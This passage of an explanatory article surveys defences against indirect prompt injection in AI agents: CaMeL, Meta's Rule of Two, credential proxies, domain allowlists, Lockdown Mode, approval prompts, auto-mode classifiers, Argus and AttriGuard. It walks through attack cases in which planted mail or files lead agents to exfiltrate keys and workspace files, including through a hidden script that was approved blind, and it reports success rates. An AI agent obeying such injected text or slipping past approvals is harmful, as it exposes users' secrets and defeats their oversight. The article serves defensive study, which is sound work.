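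Choi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on a modified AgentDojo. Without an added defence, 0.2% of 935 ordinary injections succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 data injections. A filter that looks for injected instructions detected none of the data injections.

Without policies, CaMeL let 25.0% of the attacks through because the quarantined model returned wrong values and the program used them. Its normal policies should have caught many of these, but 23.1% still succeeded. The researchers traced this to a programming error that removed the tags when the quarantined model extracted a value, and they reported it to the CaMeL team. A strict setting, which also tracks what can be inferred from a program's branching, stopped every attack but had major drawbacks.

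| Defence | Data injections that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes in the names of data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which applies policies to tool calls | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict setting | 0% | 36.5% |

Choi and colleagues had extended CaMeL's policies to cover untrusted data in the agent's final answer. That may explain why some harmless tasks failed, since many of them consist of telling the user what a message says. A company could loosen the rules for answers and keep the strict ones for payments and outgoing mail. Its agent would probably complete more tasks, but it could also tell the user something false.

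The agent did almost as much useful work with the random codes as without them. An attacker would have to guess the code to forge a field convincingly. This protection failed mainly when the agent processed a whole list, such as when it added up a set of transactions and included the attacker's false entry in the total.

An attacker doesn't always need a forgery, because a supplier's mail can state the wrong bank account and the quarantined model will extract that number correctly. CaMeL's tag would show that the number came from a mail, so a policy could hold the payment until someone had checked with the supplier.

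Developers can avoid some forged records by not using a model to extract facts that software already stores. For example, a CaMeL program can take a sender's address directly from the mail service's record. This doesn't work for an address that someone typed into the meeting notes, because a model has to extract it from the text.

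## Limits on secrets, outbound traffic and approvals in deployed products

CaMeL protects only agents that developers have built around it. A company can more easily add limits to an agent it already uses, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have described such limits in their products. These limits narrow the agent's permissions, keep credentials away from it, restrict where it can send data, or require a person to approve risky steps. Each weakens one of Willison's three conditions for data theft but seldom removes it.

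OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares injection to social engineering, in which a criminal deceives an employee instead of breaking into a computer. It describes an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that read like a routine follow-up about staff records. In testing, the attack worked half the time with one particular user request. OpenAI says filters don't usually catch such emails, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. A company whose support staff can issue refunds expects some customers to lie, so it caps the refunds. OpenAI argues that an agent needs similar limits that still hold after someone has deceived the agent.

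### The Rule of Two and a mail agent

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

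An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person's approval. A new session begins when the agent restarts with an empty context.

An agent that reads outside mail (A), sees private files (B) and can send messages (C) breaks the rule because it has all three properties. As in the earlier inbox example, removing A or B would stop the agent from doing most of its usual work. The practical choice is to limit C, either by letting the agent write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each message before it goes out.

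An injected mail could still make that agent send a salary file to a colleague who is on the trusted list but has no right to see salaries. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover misinformation or excessive permissions.

The owner might instead split the work between two sessions, one that reads the mail and saves notes and another that opens the private files and sends messages. Each session seems to follow the rule, but if the second one reads the notes, the outsider's text comes with them. Meta allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This works because the outsider's text can't make the agent send anything out once it has seen private data. Developers therefore have to count properties and also trace where text can travel, including through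 saved notes and memory.

### Narrow permissions

Narrow permissions let an agent access only the private data its task requires. In an example from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a coding agent can read a project, run approved tests and propose a repair, but cannot merge it into the product. If the agent receives a planted instruction to disable a security test, the project's own rules block the change.

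Deciding what a task requires can be difficult. The same guide describes an agent that pays invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked for. Limits on payees and amounts do not distinguish between paying an invoice and agreeing to a new contract, so OpenAI recommends separate approval for new commitments.

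Google applies the idea to websites. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a browser agent that can read some sites and both read and act on others. A separate component that never sees web content decides which sites are relevant to the task. The first version tracked only the sites on which the agent could act.

This should keep an agent buying groceries away from the user's bank. It helps less with webmail, where the outsider's message, the private mail and the means of sending that mail out are all on one site.

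### Credentials the agent can use but not read

A company can also let an agent use a credential without giving the agent access to it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how a service that runs agents for customers adopted this design. At first, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the access tokens, so an injection only had to make Claude read its own environment to get the tokens. The pipeline agents exposed their keys in the same way.

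Anthropic moved the tokens out of the container. It decided against giving them narrower permissions because that relied on guesses about what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with them. To use an outside service, Claude sends the request to a proxy program, which fetches the credential from a vault and makes the call itself. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar proxy on the user's own computer, which adds the real credential to outgoing requests while the agent sees only a placeholder. In Chrome, the password manager can sign in to a site after the user agrees, but the model has no direct access to stored passwords.

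Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasoning that credentials which never enter the agent's isolated environment can't leak from it, whoever or whatever causes the attempt. This removes the private-data condition only for the credentials themselves. A hijacked agent can still use the proxy to do anything the credentials allow, such as fetching the user's mail.

Without a copy of the key, an attacker can act only through the agent and only while it is running. An attacker with a copy could use it from anywhere until someone revoked it, as happened with Cline's publishing token. OpenAI warns in its guide that temporary tokens still carry some of this risk, because they may keep working after the service stops issuing new ones.

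The vault also protects only what somebody has put in it. An account-recovery mail stays in the inbox, where the agent can read it.

### Approved destinations and Lockdown Mode

Restrictions on outbound traffic target the third condition, a way to send data out. The usual method is a list of approved domains, but Anthropic's deployment guide for Claude Code notes that the agent can still send data to any domain on the list.

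Anthropic had this problem in Claude Cowork, an agent that works on a user's files. InfoQ (2026) reports that a malicious file made Claude upload files from the workspace to an attacker's Anthropic account. The software allowed the upload because the list of approved domains had to include Anthropic's address. Anthropic then added a proxy that accepts only the token issued for the current session, which stops uploads to someone else's account. InfoQ concludes that approving a domain grants access to every function the agent can reach through it. Superhuman made the same mistake when it approved Google Docs, which also approved Google's forms.

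Software can check the content of a request as well as its destination. OpenAI's Safe Url checks whether what ChatGPT is about to send to a third party contains information from the conversation. If it does, Safe Url either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. Chrome restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, which should exclude an address an attacker has made up to carry stolen data.

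OpenAI also offers a much stricter setting called Lockdown Mode. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. Users lose Deep Research, agent mode, file downloads and images in ordinary answers. OpenAI intends the mode for people such as executives and security teams, and says most users don't need it.

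An injection can still reach ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode and make its answer wrong. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, also says that the mode does not affect Codex's network access or automatically disable every connected app in a company's workspace. If an administrator left a mail app with permission to send, that would restore the third condition. Any network block also has to work as documented, and in ReLeak the one around Copilot's code interpreter did not.

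### An approval that hid the action

Human approval also targets the third condition, since the agent can't send anything until a person agrees. It works only if that person can tell what they are approving. *Nothing to See Here* (Padilla Soqui, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security firm Straiker in which the person approving could not tell.

A user of Google's agent platform Antigravity asked the agent to check recent emails and take care of them. One email, from an outsider, posed as a request for a company backup. The agent followed it and collected private cryptographic keys from the user's computer. Because the agent had put the steps into a script, Antigravity asked for a single approval that showed only the script's name and location. The keys then went to the attacker's server. The agent described the script and its destination in its final summary, after the upload. If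 the agent had run each step openly, Antigravity would have asked about the steps separately and shown the files and the destination, with a warning.

The account supports the explanation that the approval request left out everything the user needed to know. This is simpler than Padilla Soqui's interpretation that the agent persuaded its own user. Straiker sells protection for agents and reports no success rate. Google classed Straiker's report as a duplicate, which suggests that someone had already reported the problem.

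OpenAI's enterprise guide recommends showing an approver what an action will do, what it will affect and where any data will go. Antigravity showed none of these for the script. Displaying the whole script would have helped a programmer who read it, but few other users.

### Replacing the approver with a classifier

People also approve dangerous actions they can see clearly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accept 97% of the tool's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

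The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than developers who are. But the decline within a session fits the common complaint that people stop reading requests when they come often.

In auto mode, a classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. It blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had caught six of the 116 it missed, so asking them to check everything it allowed would have added very little.

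Anthropic also reports an injection test by Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% of attempts hijacked the models without it. Apollo Research ran a better test, writing synthetic attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic warns that neither figure is a miss rate for ordinary use, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

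People may review an agent's actions better when they make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were presumably turned down for quality rather than safety, and reviewing a plan at the start can't catch an injection that the agent hasn't read yet.

Google uses both automated checks and user confirmations in Chrome. A second Gemini model vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. It receives a description of each action but no web content, so a malicious page can't give it instructions directly. Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens banking or medical sites, and tries to ask before the agent buys something or sends a message. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes similar confirmations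 for Google's office products, along with rules about which tools an agent may use in sequence. Google can change these rules faster than it can retrain a model. Neither account gives an attack success rate, so outsiders can't judge how much the protections help.

### A check beneath the agent

The script in the Antigravity attack hid its purpose from the user, but it still had to ask the operating system to open the keys and contact a server. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, November 2026) describes Argus, software that checks such requests. Argus works in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls every program's access to files and the network.

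Argus uses a language model to list the files and sites named in what the user typed and what the user wants done with each, then discards anything that the user's own words don't support. The agent may also work freely in its own folder and contact sites on an administrator's list. If it tries to send data anywhere else, change files outside its permitted folders or delete files that existed before the session, the kernel holds the operation until Argus decides.

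Argus also tracks secrets. Once a program has read a file of credentials, it needs further review before it can send data, even to a site on the administrator's list. The same applies to any program that receives data from it. A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, decides cases that fixed rules can't settle. Argus stops only the program responsible, so the agent can look for another way to finish its task. After ten blocks, Argus ends the session.

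The researchers tested it with 126 attacks and 43 harmless tasks. They ran each one five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once.

| Model | Successful attacks without Argus | Successful attacks with Argus | Harmless tasks that set off an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 123 of 126 | 49 of 126 | 0 of 43 |
| GLM-5.2 | 78 of 126 | 47 of 126 | 12 of 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 of 126 | 35 of 126 | 2 of 43 |
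| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 of 126 | 0 of 126 | 0 of 43 |

These counts come from the paper's detailed results. Its summary gives lower rates for the unprotected agents, apparently because it leaves out 15 attacks meant to disable Argus. None of those attacks disabled it.

Kashyap and colleagues report that agents with Argus withstood 74.1% of attacks on average. This figure includes attacks that the models refused by themselves, so it is not the share that Argus blocked. By the counts above, agents without Argus withstood about 40%. Argus reduced successful attacks from 302 to 131, or by 57%.

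Argus worked best against attacks that ran commands or stole credentials. It was much weaker against attacks that used ordinary file reads, searches or web requests, where every model except Opus withstood only 20% to 47% of them. Theft from a mailbox might be hard to catch for the same reason, since a mail program contacts the same server whoever the recipient is. Argus also runs only on Linux and can't follow a task across several independent agents.

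After a false alarm, the agents usually found another way to finish the task, so Argus lowered the share of completed tasks by only 0.7 percentage points on average. With GPT-5.1, agents protected by Argus completed more tasks than those protected by CaMeL and withstood slightly more attacks, although Argus's developers had designed the benchmark for defences like their own.

### Asking what caused a tool call

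AttriGuard, which He and colleagues published in March 2026, tests whether the user's request is enough to explain the agent's proposed action. It doesn't need a list of permitted files or sites. Before each tool call, it reruns the step with altered copies of the outside text that keep the information but remove wording that could direct the agent. If the agent still proposes roughly the same call, AttriGuard allows it.

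Suppose a user wants a summary of the inbox, and one message contains an instruction to forward a recovery mail. The agent would still fetch the messages in the second run, because the summary requires them. It would probably not forward anything in that run, so AttriGuard would block the forwarding.

In tests with four models, none of the fixed attacks succeeded. Useful work fell by about 3%, and the agent used about twice as many tokens. The researchers then let an automated attacker that knew the defence keep revising its text. It succeeded 6.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for other defences that had done well on fixed attacks. That is a large improvement, but the defence still depends on how a model responds to the altered text rather than on a limit built into the architecture, and the researchers say they can't prove it is secure.

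They also exclude tasks in which the user lets outside text decide what the agent does, such as completing a to-do list that an attacker can edit. The Antigravity user who asked the agent to take care of the emails came close to this. Argus would have had a better chance of stopping that attack, because the user had named neither the keys nor the server. But when a request is vague, any defence has less to compare the agent's actions with.

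### Convenience and acceptable risk

Strict limits have drawbacks even when they work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolation as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more code changes than others, though people who chose auto mode may have been more productive anyway. At the software company Gusto, auto mode's classifier refuses an action in about one session in ten. Anthropic presents this as proof that the classifier is useful, but doesn't say how many of the refused actions were legitimate.

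Users also switch off protections that annoy them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests turned off. OpenAI warns in its enterprise guide that obstructive controls can push employees towards tools their company doesn't supervise. A slightly weaker limit that people leave on may therefore protect them better than a strict one that they turn off or avoid.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues for accepting some risk. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. Such access is now routine, and Anthropic says it makes its developers more productive. As agents do more of the work of a person or a team, companies lose more by not using them. Anthropic sells these agents, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI comparing prompt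 injection to scams, which nobody expects to eliminate either. Companies still use e-mail even though some employees fall for phishing.

How far this argument goes depends on what an agent can do without anyone else's approval. If a hijacked coding agent can only propose a bad change, a reviewer can reject it, and the company loses a little time. The company can also replace a stolen password if it notices the theft, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's medical letter to a stranger.

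OpenAI puts "Elevated Risk" labels on some features that connect its products to the network, so that users can decide whether to turn them on. That is reasonable when only their own data is at risk, but a person who connects a work inbox also puts at risk the data of everyone who has written to it.
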